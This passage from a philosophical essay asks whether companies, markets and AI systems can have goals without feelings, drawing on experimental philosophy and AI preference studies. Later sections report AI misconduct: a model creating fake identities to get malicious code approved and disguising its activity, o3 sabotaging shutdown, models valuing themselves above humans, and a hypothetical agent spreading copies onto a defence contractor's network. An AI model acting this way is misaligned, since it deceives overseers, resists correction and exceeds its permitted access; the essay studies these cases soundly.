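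But companies already show that an attributed goal and a functional one can differ. Suppose everyone at a mining company sincerely agrees that its first goal is safety, but the company pays its managers by the tonne shipped, and they postpone repairs year after year. An insurer who relied on the attributed goal would charge too little, while one who noticed that the company keeps finding ways to protect its output would set a better price. Tuomela could reply that people who act like this have not really accepted safety as the company's goal. But then we would have to find out the company's goal by watching how it behaves.

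## How do people understand talk of what companies and markets want?

The argument from precedent assumes that people who say a company wants something don't mean that it feels anything. The only support given so far is that it sounds natural to add that the company feels nothing. Psychologists and philosophers have also tested the assumption by asking people to rate sentences and judge short stories about companies and markets.

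### What Acme can want and what it can feel

In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published studies about a fictional company called Acme. In one of them, people rated ten sentences from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences gave Acme a state that philosophers don't usually think requires experience, such as intending to release a product or wanting to change its image. The other five gave it a state that seems to require experience, such as great joy or excruciating pain. The first five sentences averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, and the other five between 2.1 and 4.7, according to the ratings reprinted in Sytsma and Machery's *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*.

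Later accounts disagree about some of the scores. The table in Sytsma and Machery gives 6.6 for "intends", 6.3 for "wants" and 4.7 for great joy. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, gives 6.3 for "intends" and 3.7 for great joy. Reuter's figures are probably right, because some scores in the table seem to be matched with the wrong sentences. The table gives only 2.5 for "experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising", but Knobe and Prinz were surprised by how high people rated that sentence. The gap between the two kinds of sentence is the same either way.

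Knobe and Prinz then tried to isolate the effect of the word "feeling". People gave "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" an average rating of 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" only 2.8. The ratings for being upset and feeling upset were 5.3 and 1.9. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people think a company can regret a decision or be upset, but can't feel regret or feel upset. They also found that ordinary writing follows the same pattern. According to Reuter, phrases like "Microsoft intends" are common, while phrases that attribute feelings to Microsoft do not occur.

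Sytsma and Machery gave the ten original sentences to 51 students at the University of Pittsburgh, and gave 22 others a list of things that Acme might do. These are some of the averages:

| Sentence about Acme | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| It intends to release a new product this January | 6.5 |
| It wants to change its corporate image | 6.1 |
| It is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.0 |
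| It is now experiencing great joy | 2.9 |
| It is feeling excruciating pain | 1.6 |
| It is building a new factory | 6.7 |
| It is suing GenCorp | 6.2 |
| It has insomnia | 2.0 |
| It is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 |

The students accepted talk of Acme's intentions and wants about as readily as talk of its lawsuit and its new factory. They found talk of its pain about as odd as talk of its insomnia. Sytsma and Machery use the last four rows to challenge Knobe and Prinz's explanation. People may reject talk of Acme's joy because it can't smile, laugh or cry, even if they have no view about whether it has experiences.

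Knobe and Prinz had anticipated something like this and imagined a department at Microsoft that watches the company's cash flow and sends a warning when it falls too low. The other departments then stop work on their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Knobe and Prinz argued that this state has roughly the causes and effects of depression, so a company could behave as a depressed person does. Sytsma and Machery reply that few people asked about Acme will imagine such a department. They add that people may think of depression as something more concrete than a general pattern of causes and effects.

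This reply is persuasive, but the argument from precedent doesn't require settling the dispute. Listeners accept talk of Acme's wants and reject talk of its joy, whether they reject the joy because Acme has no experiences or because it has no face. A more serious limitation is that the ratings measure how natural a sentence sounds, not what people take it to mean. Someone could find it natural to say that Acme wants a new image and still think that somebody at Acme feels the wish.

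### Does the word "feeling" matter?

The sentences about regret and being upset differed in context as well as in the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" gives a cause, while "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" does not. To separate the two differences, the philosopher Adam Arico compared sentences with and without "feeling" in a 2010 paper, first with no context in either sentence and then with context in both. The word made no significant difference in either comparison, but adding context did. Each comparison involved about 60 people, which would normally be enough to detect a gap of three points on a seven-point scale.

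Other results also suggest that the word "feeling" has little effect by itself. Sytsma and Machery found no significant difference between "Microsoft is feeling depressed" and "Microsoft is depressed". When Knobe and Prinz checked their odd result about the sudden urge, people rated "feeling a sudden urge" 3.9 and "experiencing a sudden urge" 2.9.

These results weaken the claim that the word "feeling" separates acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, but they don't undermine the larger contrast between wants and pains. The sentence about Acme "getting depressed" scored only 1.9 in Pittsburgh, even though it doesn't contain "feeling". Regret may be a special case. Companies often say that they regret a delay or an error, and readers understand this as an official statement, so a sentence about a company's regret could sound natural because it is familiar.

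The choice of sentences can also affect the result. Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben showed this by recruiting undergraduates as experimenters and giving each of them one of two opposite hypotheses about which mental states people attribute to groups. The undergraduates wrote sentences to test their hypothesis, and other people rated the sentences online. The ratings tended to favour the hypothesis the writer had been given. Knobe and Prinz's list shows how this might happen, because one of its sentences said that Acme was "vividly imagining a purple square", which would be unusual to say about a person too.

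Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found that Americans and people in Hong Kong were both less willing to attribute feelings to groups than to individuals, but the difference was smaller in Hong Kong. How reluctant people are to attribute feelings to a company therefore probably depends partly on how they think about groups in general, and Pittsburgh students may not be typical.

### Do people mean the company or its members?

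Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, raise a more fundamental problem. They argue that people generally interpret a statement about a group's mental state distributively, as a statement about its members. On this reading, "Acme believes that its profits will rise" means that Acme's members believe this, just as "the family is tired" means that the people in the family are tired. If they are right, the experiments show nothing about whether people think a company itself can have beliefs without feelings.

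If Phelan and colleagues are right, a listener who accepts that "Acme wants a new image" need not believe that something without feelings can want things. The listener could reasonably refuse to talk the same way about a machine, because it has no members.

Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, tested whether people can think of a group's intentions separately from its members'. They built on Knobe's earlier finding that people are more likely to call a bad side effect intentional than a good one. In their first experiment, one group of people read about a company's board that is told a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The board replies that it doesn't care about the environment and wants only profit, and the programme goes ahead. A second group read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment. Both groups rated from 0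 to 8 how far they agreed that the board had brought about the effect intentionally.

The later experiments changed the story to discourage people from thinking about individual members. In one version, every board member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed. In another, the chairman announced the decision, which gave readers one obvious person to hold responsible. The last version mentioned a company called ACME Inc. but no people.

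| Who acts in the story | People tested | Harm was intentional | Help was intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board that says it doesn't care | 65 | 7.48 | 1.29 |
| A board whose members all opposed the programme | 102 | 6.94 | 3.81 |
| The same board, with its chairman announcing the decision | 103 | 7.10 | 4.38 |
| ACME Inc., with no people mentioned | 206 | 6.79 | 4.10 |

About three quarters of those who read that every board member had opposed the harmful programme still agreed that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. This is hard to explain if people think a board's intentions are just those of its members. Most readers apparently accepted that a group can intend something all its members oppose, much as the company in List and Pettit's example gave up a pay rise that all its employees wanted to keep.

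In a further experiment, 411 people rated the intentions of both the board and its members. The story named three members and said that the board's rules kept their personal views from influencing the decision. Some participants read that the three supported the programme, and others that they opposed it. Opposition lowered the average rating of the members' own intentions from 6.01 to 5.08, but lowered the board's rating only from 6.00 to 5.61. The difference between harm and help in the board's ratings also remained after Michael and Szigeti controlled for each person's ratings of the members.

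These results count against the claim that people always read such statements distributively. But they also show that participants did not clearly separate the group from its members. Participants rated the intentions of three people above the midpoint, even though those people had tried to stop the programme and had no influence over it. Michael and Szigeti correctly point out that a group's intention is compatible with intentions in its members. It is still odd to say that someone intended an effect of a decision she fought. Some participants may have chosen high numbers to express disapproval.

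Disapproval may also explain some of the ratings of the companies. In the functional sense, ACME Inc. has the same goal, profit, in both versions of its story, and the effect on the environment is a by-product. Yet 87 percent of participants agreed that it intentionally harmed the environment in one version, while only 44 percent agreed that it intentionally helped in the other. On average, they rated the blame it deserved at 7.05 and the praise at 4.11. Saying that a company intended some damage may therefore convey more about how bad the damage was than about what the company was trying to achieve.

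This limits what the experiments can show about goals. The questions were about a side effect, and people may apply stricter standards when they judge what a company was aiming at. It would have helped to ask the same participants to predict what ACME would do if a cleaner programme became equally profitable. Someone who thinks the company aims at profit should expect it to have no preference between the two programmes, while someone who thinks it aims at damage should expect it to keep its existing one.

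### Anger without sympathy

Listeners can blame a company without feeling sorry for it. A 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner helps to explain why, although it did not include companies. According to Reuter, more than 1,200 people compared pairs of beings and said, for example, whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. The beings included a baby, an adult, a dead person, several animals, a robot and God.

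The answers fell along two dimensions. People who rated a being as capable of hunger and fear also rated it as capable of pain and pleasure, and the researchers called this dimension experience. The other, which they called agency, included planning, memory and thought. Together the two accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the data. People judge whether it would be wrong to harm something mainly by how much experience they think it has, but they rely more on agency when judging whether it can itself do wrong.

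Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier applied this distinction to companies in *Corporations are Cyborgs*. They found that people regard companies as able to think but not to feel, so companies that do wrong make people angry, but companies that suffer a wrong get little sympathy. This matches List's view that a company can be responsible for what it does while having no moral claims for its own sake. The finding also means that people can take a company's intentions seriously enough to be angry about them without supposing that the company is conscious.

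However, the two dimensions do not exactly match the philosophical distinction. In a later experiment that Reuter describes, Sytsma and Machery told people about a robot that could tell colours apart or avoid harmful stimuli. People without philosophical training rated the claim that the robot saw red at 5.15 and the claim that it felt pain at 2.54, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). People with a background in philosophy mostly denied that it saw red.

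Philosophers count seeing red as an experience just as much as feeling pain. When most other people say the robot sees red, they may mean only that it can pick out red things, which is a functional sense of "see", much like the sense of "want" in the argument from precedent. If so, they sort mental states by whether a state can be pleasant or painful rather than by whether there is something it is like to be in it. This would still leave room for wants without feeling, but someone who agrees that a machine wants something and feels no pain may not have taken a position on whether it is conscious.

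### Would people hear a machine's wants in the same way?

People may deny that Acme has feelings because it is a company. Knobe and Prinz tested this with a story in which a sorceress gives a chair a mind, and the chair begins to think, plan, make requests and complain when people don't carry them out properly. Sytsma and Machery report that people gave an average of 5.6 out of 7 when asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8 for Acme.

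A chair is no more like a human body than a company is. Knobe and Prinz therefore suggested that people may object specifically to attributing feelings to things made up of other agents. Sytsma and Machery offer the simpler explanation that the chair is an individual and people expect it to show the usual signs of happiness and sadness.

Both explanations give reason to doubt that people will hear "the AI system wants to keep running" in the same way as "Acme wants to change its corporate image". The first gives no reason to expect listeners to deny an AI system feelings, because the system isn't made up of other agents. The second suggests that whether listeners attribute feelings to the system depends largely on how it behaves. A program that sets prices shows no signs of joy or distress, but a chatbot can make requests, complain and describe itself as sad. Listeners may think the chatbot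 feels a desire even if the speaker meant only that it will work around obstacles to its goal.

The robot that saw red suggests that this won't always happen. People denied that it felt pain, although it was an individual and avoided harmful stimuli. But the story described only simple reactions, whereas the chair had been given a whole mind. Neither case closely resembles an AI system that talks fluently and whose makers may say it has no feelings. Still, the two cases suggest that speakers can't count on the company precedent, because listeners may not take "want" in its functional sense when it is said of a machine that talks like a person.

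### A market that climbs

The effect of goal wording is easier to isolate in talk about markets than in talk about companies, because a stock index has no managers whose wishes the speaker could really be describing. *Metaphors and the market* (Morris, Sheldon and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of verb in reports about share prices. Agent metaphors describe a price as if it were moving itself, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher", while object metaphors describe it as a thing that outside forces move, as in "the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff".

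In the first study, students at Cornell University read about six days of Nasdaq trading, three when the index rose and three when it fell. Each day came with a short comment that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or plain words. Some students saw the day's prices in a chart, and others saw them in a table. The students then forecast where the index would close the next day, on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change. They also said what they thought the commentator expected.

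Students who saw charts and read agent metaphors gave an average forecast of 4.73 after a rise and 3.22 after a fall. The difference of 1.51 measures how far they expected the day's trend to continue. The table gives this difference for each group.

| Wording of the comment | Own forecast, chart | Own forecast, numbers | Commentator's supposed forecast, chart | Commentator's supposed forecast, numbers |
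|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphor | 1.51 | 1.05 | 2.51 | 1.58 |
| Object metaphor | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Plain words | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

When people saw charts, agent metaphors roughly tripled the expectation that the trend would continue, but when they saw tables of numbers, the wording made no significant difference. The expectation was mistaken, since economists have found that one day's movement in the market does not predict the next day's.

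Morris and colleagues think that the verb "climbed" leads readers to picture the index as a creature with a purpose, and that a line on a chart makes this easier. But their data fit a more ordinary explanation at least as well. Readers may have taken "climbed" as a hint that the commentator thought the rise was meaningful, and then deferred to someone who seemed to know. When the researchers controlled for what each student thought the commentator expected, the wording no longer had a significant effect on the student's own forecast.

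They reply that a hint from the commentator should work equally well with charts and with numbers. But for the students' own forecasts, the difference between the two formats was not statistically reliable, so it can't rule out the ordinary explanation that students were taking a hint. The test that controlled for the commentator's view is also inconclusive, because students answered both questions about the same day on the same scale, and some may have assumed that the commentator agreed with them.

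The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. It reports that 64 students took part, but its main tests have 104 degrees of freedom, a figure that depends on the number of participants. With the four groups in that analysis, 64 students would give 60 degrees of freedom, and 104 would require 108 students. The mismatch may be only a reporting error, but it is a reason to repeat the study before relying on the size of the effect.

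The other studies concern how commentators choose their words. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of the Dow, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 from a nightly programme on the business channel CNBC in the first half of 2000. They classified 569 as agent metaphors, 433 as object metaphors and 452 as plain. Agent metaphors made up a larger share on days when prices rose, and object metaphors on days when they fell. The same was true of 774 descriptions from the following winter.

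To find out whether commentators talk this way simply because the news is good, the researchers asked 70 Stanford students to describe charts aloud. They told some that the line was the Nasdaq, an indicator of the local job market, and others that it was an index of energy shortages. Both groups described rising lines as more active and self-driven than falling ones, even though a rise in energy shortages was bad news. Their wording followed the shape of the line and reflected no knowledge of what was moving it. Listeners therefore can't learn anything about the next day from a verb such as "climbed", but the Cornell study suggests that some will think they can.

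The Cornell study tested verbs of movement, not the word "want", so its results may not carry over exactly to sentences about goals. Explicit goal wording plausibly creates at least as strong an expectation, because persistence is part of having a goal. Someone who hears that Acme wants to change its corporate image will expect it to hire another advertising agency if the first one fails. That expectation is reasonable if Acme has a budget and a manager for the project. Someone who hears that the market wants lower interest rates may expect the same persistence, although no one in the market has the job of trying again.

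## How much of the case for firms carries over to AI systems?

Companies show that a claim like "it wants to keep running" can be true, in the functional sense, of something that probably feels nothing. But we still need to know whether it is true of an AI system. A company consists of people, has written aims and usually lasts for years. None of this holds straightforwardly for a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

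### Social hardware

In his 2021 paper on group agency and AI, List suggests that a group agent is itself a kind of artificial intelligence, with social rather than electronic hardware. Like the functionalists, he thinks that agency can be supported by different materials, such as neurons, circuits, or people who follow a company's procedures. He takes the phrase "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for institutions and voting rules when viewing them as computations.

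The factory board illustrates List's point, since a computer could run its premise-based procedure. He adds that companies and AI systems both have to combine information from different sources and revise their beliefs when new information arrives.

The parallel implies that an AI system could be an agent, but we can't use it to identify which ones are, since even a pocket calculator has electronic hardware. In his paper on free will, List describes a test that requires more than successful prediction. When a committee member raises her arm to vote, her intention to vote yes explains the movement because she would have kept her arm down without it, and with it she would have raised her arm even in slightly different circumstances. Her exact brain state is a worse explanation, because many other brain states would also have raised her arm. By the same standard, a goal explains an AI system's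 behaviour if the system would not behave that way without the goal, and with it would do so even in slightly different circumstances. List thinks we have good reason to view many AI systems as agents, but he leaves open whether any current one has free will.

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, had already used the parallel to argue that artificial agents should have rights like a company's if they meet the same conditions. She considers the objection that a company has members and a machine does not, and replies that a company's agency is not the sum of its members' agency. That is true of the company that bought the guard, but it doesn't show that a company could do without members. Laukyte notes that the difference matters for moral judgment. List and Pettit think a company can judge right from wrong because its members can. She accepts that a machine cannot acquire the ability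 this way, but thinks robots might one day learn it by observing people.

Her version of the parallel also sets weaker requirements for machines than List's. She treats talk of an artificial agent's motives as a way of explaining its behaviour, and adds that a thermostat does not really want anything.

### Made of people, or made by them

List accepts that people constitute a company, whereas they usually only cause an AI system to exist and to be as it is. If everyone at a mining company lost all interest in mining overnight, including in the wages it pays, the company would soon stop pursuing copper, because nobody else carries out its plans. But if everyone who built a language model lost interest in it, a copy already running on somebody else's computer would go on as before.

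In one way this makes it easier to say that an AI system's goals are its own. List and Pettit needed the voting puzzle to show that a company's goals are not simply its members' goals. A referee objected that List had no comparable theorem for AI systems. He answered that he didn't need one, since an AI system has no members whose attitudes could settle what it believes or wants. He compares its developers to parents, who do much to make a person what she is without her actions becoming theirs. (How much blame the developers should bear is a separate matter.)

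But the same difference gives critics of the argument from precedent their best reply, which is that a company's wants come from people with feelings, while an AI system contains no such people.

The company that bought the guard against electrocution is a good test of this reply because its employees all opposed the purchase, so it can't simply have adopted the goal from them. The goal still depended on their desires and beliefs, though. They wanted to be safe and to be paid, they had opinions about the danger, and they accepted the procedure. Someone then phoned the suppliers because it was her job, and presumably she wanted her wages. So people with desires of their own did the work of achieving the company's goal, even though none of them had wanted it.

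I think this means that the critics are wrong about where a company's aims come from but right about what keeps it working towards them. An AI system needs some other source of effort, and the chess program shows that it can have one. A critic could answer that the program got its goal from programmers who wanted it to win. That explains where the goal came from, but the program will keep playing to win even after the programmers stop wanting it to.

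Unlike a chess program, a language model learns from text by people who wanted things, complained about their jobs and tried to persuade one another, so its apparent wants may come from theirs. These apparent wants could be mere imitation, as Boudry thinks, or they could steer what the model does in new situations, as a child's tastes do even when she got them from her parents. We can't tell which from their origin alone.

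### Aims that nobody wrote down

To find out a company's goals, an outsider can read its budget and look at what it pays its managers for. Such documents can mislead, as at the mining company that said it valued safety but paid by the tonne. But the pay scheme also partly determines what managers do, so reading it helps predict their behaviour.

AI developers write documents too. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude, and most chatbots receive written instructions, called a system prompt, before a user types anything. But a developer can't write a goal into a trained model the way a board writes a target into a budget. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib explain why in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how the law should treat AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The developer first trains a model to predict text, then rewards some of its answers,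 penalises others, and rewards it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. The model's goals are whatever general tendencies it picked up in training, combined with the system prompt, the user's request and its situation.

Arbel and colleagues compare training an AI system to scolding a puppy for urinating in the house. The puppy may learn to avoid the living room but still urinate in the bedroom. Its owner could remember every scolding and still not know what the puppy had learned. OpenAI had a similar surprise in April 2025, when an update to the model behind ChatGPT made it flatter users and reinforce their doubts and negative emotions. The company had not listed flattery among its aims, and it traced the behavior partly to the weight it had given users' feedback as a reward.

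Although a model's goals are harder to look up than a company's, researchers can test them more easily by experiment. Nobody can rerun Ford under a hundred different taxes, but anyone with access to a model can start it afresh as often as they like, change one thing at a time and watch what happens.

### How steady are a model's preferences?

Much of the experimental work so far has made models choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented these in pairs to 23 language models and made each model say which it would prefer.

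They then looked for trios of outcomes that a model ranked in a circle, as the three investors' majority did with interest rates. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of all trios, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale of value could reproduce the answers. On their scale, each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some wavering. The chance that the model chooses x over y is

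P(x over y) = F( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where F(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the parrot has an average value of 1 and a kayak has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot F(1), or about 84 percent, of the time. Such scales fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that some of these are alarming, because they found models that valued themselves above humans.

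How much this shows depends partly on how Mazeika and colleagues handled the order of the options, since some models tend to choose whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. They put each question in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels the bias but also hides it. Suppose a model chooses the parrot over the kayak 90 percent of the time when the parrot comes first and 30 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 60 percent, so the model counts as mildly preferring the parrot. But always guessing that it will choose the first option would be right 80 percent of the time, while always guessing the parrot would be right only 60 percent of the time.

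*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a direct check in which researchers offer a model the same thing under two labels. A model that responds only to what is on offer should give each label half the probability, and researchers can read these probabilities from the model without having it choose. The paper makes this even split one of the conditions for treating a model's choices as stable preferences, and stresses that a language model's architecture does not guarantee that it will meet those conditions.

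Another worry is that the models' choices in *Utility Engineering* had no effect on which outcome occurred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models begin the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures, and then had to do the version it chose. Most models chose the short version more often for tedious jobs, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

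In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and tended to avoid those whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The size of the effect implies that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven, although they disagreed somewhat about which questions were of this kind. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent because they see no obvious source for them in the training objectives. But the dislike of tedious work may come from the training text, in which people often complain about it.

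As in the earlier study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. But several models' choices again depended heavily on the order of the options, an effect that Wang and colleagues removed statistically before ranking the tasks. They also report that Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence in a study of models' choices from the same year.

A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scales of value to the choices seven models made about religion, animals, countries and policy. The scales correctly predicted 94 percent of the choices held back for testing, yet the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

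Both results can be right. Choosing between two options on a list involves no obstacle, so a ranking alone is not a goal in the functional sense. A model that chooses a job with 10 temperatures over one with 20 might do nothing to shorten the job when it is assigned 20. Similarly, the firms all charged 60 and looked alike until the tax changed their conditions.

### Evidence that would count

List's conditions for agency suggest what to look for next, and there is already some evidence of beliefs. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found parts of language models that encode where places are and when things happened, and do so reliably even when the prompt is reworded. He also cites Levinstein and Herrmann's answer to the suspicion that models only reproduce statistical patterns. They argue that an accurate picture of the facts may help a model predict text, just as it helps people plan a trip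 from Prague to Toronto, so a model may acquire something like beliefs as a by-product of its training.

Goals need a different kind of test. Suppose a developer suspects that a model aims to keep itself running. She could give the model evidence that it is about to be switched off, then block its first attempt to prevent this. If it has the goal, it should try another way, even after she rewords its instructions without changing their meaning. She could also look for an internal state that seems to encode the goal. If suppressing that state ended the attempts but left the model's other abilities intact, she would have found the counterpart of the committee member's intention to vote.

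The test for attributing goals to an AI system has to distinguish a reworded prompt from new instructions. A chatbot that argues for a tax cut when one user asks it to, and against the cut when another does, may still have goals, just as a law firm does even though it argues for whichever side hires it. But if a model's aim changes when someone merely swaps the order of two sentences in the prompt, there is little point in attributing that aim to it.

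Fourie describes an incident that comes close to such a test. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber-security abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It persisted towards an outcome and changed its methods when it met resistance, so "it was trying to get the code approved" seems true in the functional sense. But according to Fourie, the model was pursuing a goal it had been given, so the incident is better evidence that models can pursue assigned goals than that they have goals nobody assigned.

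Some philosophers would reject all evidence of this sort. Fourie summarises the enactivist view, on which an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, have standards set by what it needs to keep existing, and actively regulate its interactions with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions and conclude that current language models are not agents. A company arguably comes closer to meeting them, since it decides whom to hire and fails if it keeps losing money. An enactivist could therefore accept the case for firms and deny that any of it carries over to AI systems, although enactivists who think that only living things are agents would exclude companies too.

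### Which thing has the goal?

A company has a registered name and its own assets, so people usually know which company they are talking about. It is less clear what "the AI" refers to. List says that the agent is the whole system and not the computer it runs on, just as the human agent is the person and not her brain. But a single conversation with a model may move between chips on different continents, and one model can hold many conversations at once. "The AI" could refer to at least three things.

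| Candidate | What it is | A goal it might have | What would end the pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained system that all its copies share | Avoiding tedious work, whoever the user is | Retraining it |
| A running copy | One conversation or job, with its own instructions and memory | Organising this user's poetry reading | Closing the conversation |
| A group of copies | Several copies that divide up a project | Speeding up a home network | Stopping enough of them, or cutting off what they share |

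Experiments on AI preferences mostly concern the model rather than any single copy of it. Researchers put each question to a separate copy, so a coherent ranking is a pattern across many copies. That pattern doesn't make the copies a group agent, just as a shared preference for cheap bread doesn't make shoppers one.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which query other companies' models and send out cheaper ones to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which system decided to use the contractor's network.

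One proposal is that the law should draw the boundaries of an AI agent around shared goals. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. But if the twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, they are in effect a single agent with two bodies, and only a penalty that falls on both will work.

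This complicates the typology Fourie proposes for AI. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which makes eight combinations. A company has legal, collective, non-human agency, which he calls conventional. He discusses AI systems mainly as individuals and considers their legal agency controversial. Yet the 17 copies of Claude might be one individual, a collective or a mere crowd, depending on how their goals are related.

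The choice of unit also changes what we should expect. Closing one conversation defeats the goal of staying in operation if that goal belongs to the running copy, but not if it belongs to the model, since other copies carry on. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by the research group Palisade that tested whether models would resist a shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when its instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held the only copy of them.

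Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. Another possibility is that a warning about never running again evokes the many stories in which machines fight for survival. One test would be to tell the model that other copies exist but have been given a different task. If the model resists in order to finish its own task, the existence of those copies should not reduce its resistance.

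The answer has practical consequences. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. As Arbel and colleagues point out, that commitment can reassure an AI agent only if what the agent cares about survives in the weights.

### Corporations run by AI systems

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a unit rather than wait for someone to discover the right one. They call it an A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The AI system in charge would have a secure digital key and could issue limited permissions to others, for example to spend up to $100. The law would treat an action as the A-corp's only if the action carried the right credentials, so nobody would have to work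 out whether two copies were the same agent.

They expect coherent goals to follow. AI agents need money and computing power to do almost anything, so those in charge of an A-corp would give control of its assets only to systems that shared their goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources to rivals and disappear.

The evidence about ordinary firms makes this seem optimistic. Alchian also expected competition to weed out failing firms, but the Indian textile companies neglected their machines for years and survived. The department store Cyert and March studied managed well enough with targets that did not have to be consistent with each other. Competition might work faster among AI systems, which can copy a successful arrangement in minutes. Even then, survival would show only that an A-corp had covered its costs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also supervised the experiments by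 Wang and colleagues, so the two works are not independent support for the view that models have stable goals.

Organisations that mix people and AI systems will probably become common first. *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a workshop held by the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford in July 2025, included the question of whether AI systems could be members of group agents. But an A-corp would be a better test of the argument from precedent, because it would have a company's budgets and contracts but no employees who want their wages. If it replaced a bankrupt supplier and built up stock before an announced tax while its human owner paid no attention, it would be hard to maintain that a company's persistence has to come from its employees' feelings.

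## Why do people call corporations "slow AI"?

Some writers think that ordinary corporations, run by people, are already AI systems, only slower ones. The label "slow AI" goes back to the science fiction writer Charles Stross, but the idea is centuries older. People who accept the idea disagree about what follows from it, and some use it to argue that nobody should worry about AI.

### From Leviathan to flesh and blood

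In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described the state as "an artificial man" that people build for their own protection. Sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, and reward and punishment are its nerves. Hobbes also asked why we shouldn't say that an engine driven by springs and wheels, like a watch, has an artificial life. He meant the analogy to support a political theory, not as a warning, since he thought people were in much more danger without a state.

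Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), compared organisations to machines as a warning. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that an organisation that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, whatever its parts are made of. He worried that machines give us what we ask for, which may not be what we want. He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it from their son's employer as compensation for his death. Wiener's worry doesn't depend on the machine feeling anything, though the story is not evidence about corporations.

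In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) went beyond analogy and argued that a corporation fits the definition of an agent in a leading AI textbook. The textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as a robot's cameras and motors. Kuipers also considered a corporation intelligent because it makes plans to achieve its goals and uses its resources to carry them out. It keeps its knowledge in databases and in its employees' heads, and it reasons through procedures, such as managers checking one person's proposal against the company's priorities.

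Kuipers argues that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member, citing Apple's dismissal of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. The dismissal shows that Apple was not Jobs, but perhaps Apple was only the managers who defeated him. Kuipers accepts that the dismissal was office politics, and replies that such politics is how a company decides, much as competition between neurons settles what a brain does next. The textbook definition of an agent is also a low bar, since a thermostat meets it with a sensor and a switch. List's three conditions better support the claim that companies are agents.

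Kuipers doubted that corporations are conscious, and inferred that they have no conscience either, because they can't feel guilt. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small. In the worst future he described, people would live among corporations as dairy cows live among people, subjugated but in no danger of extinction. He did not think this future was inevitable.

### December 2017

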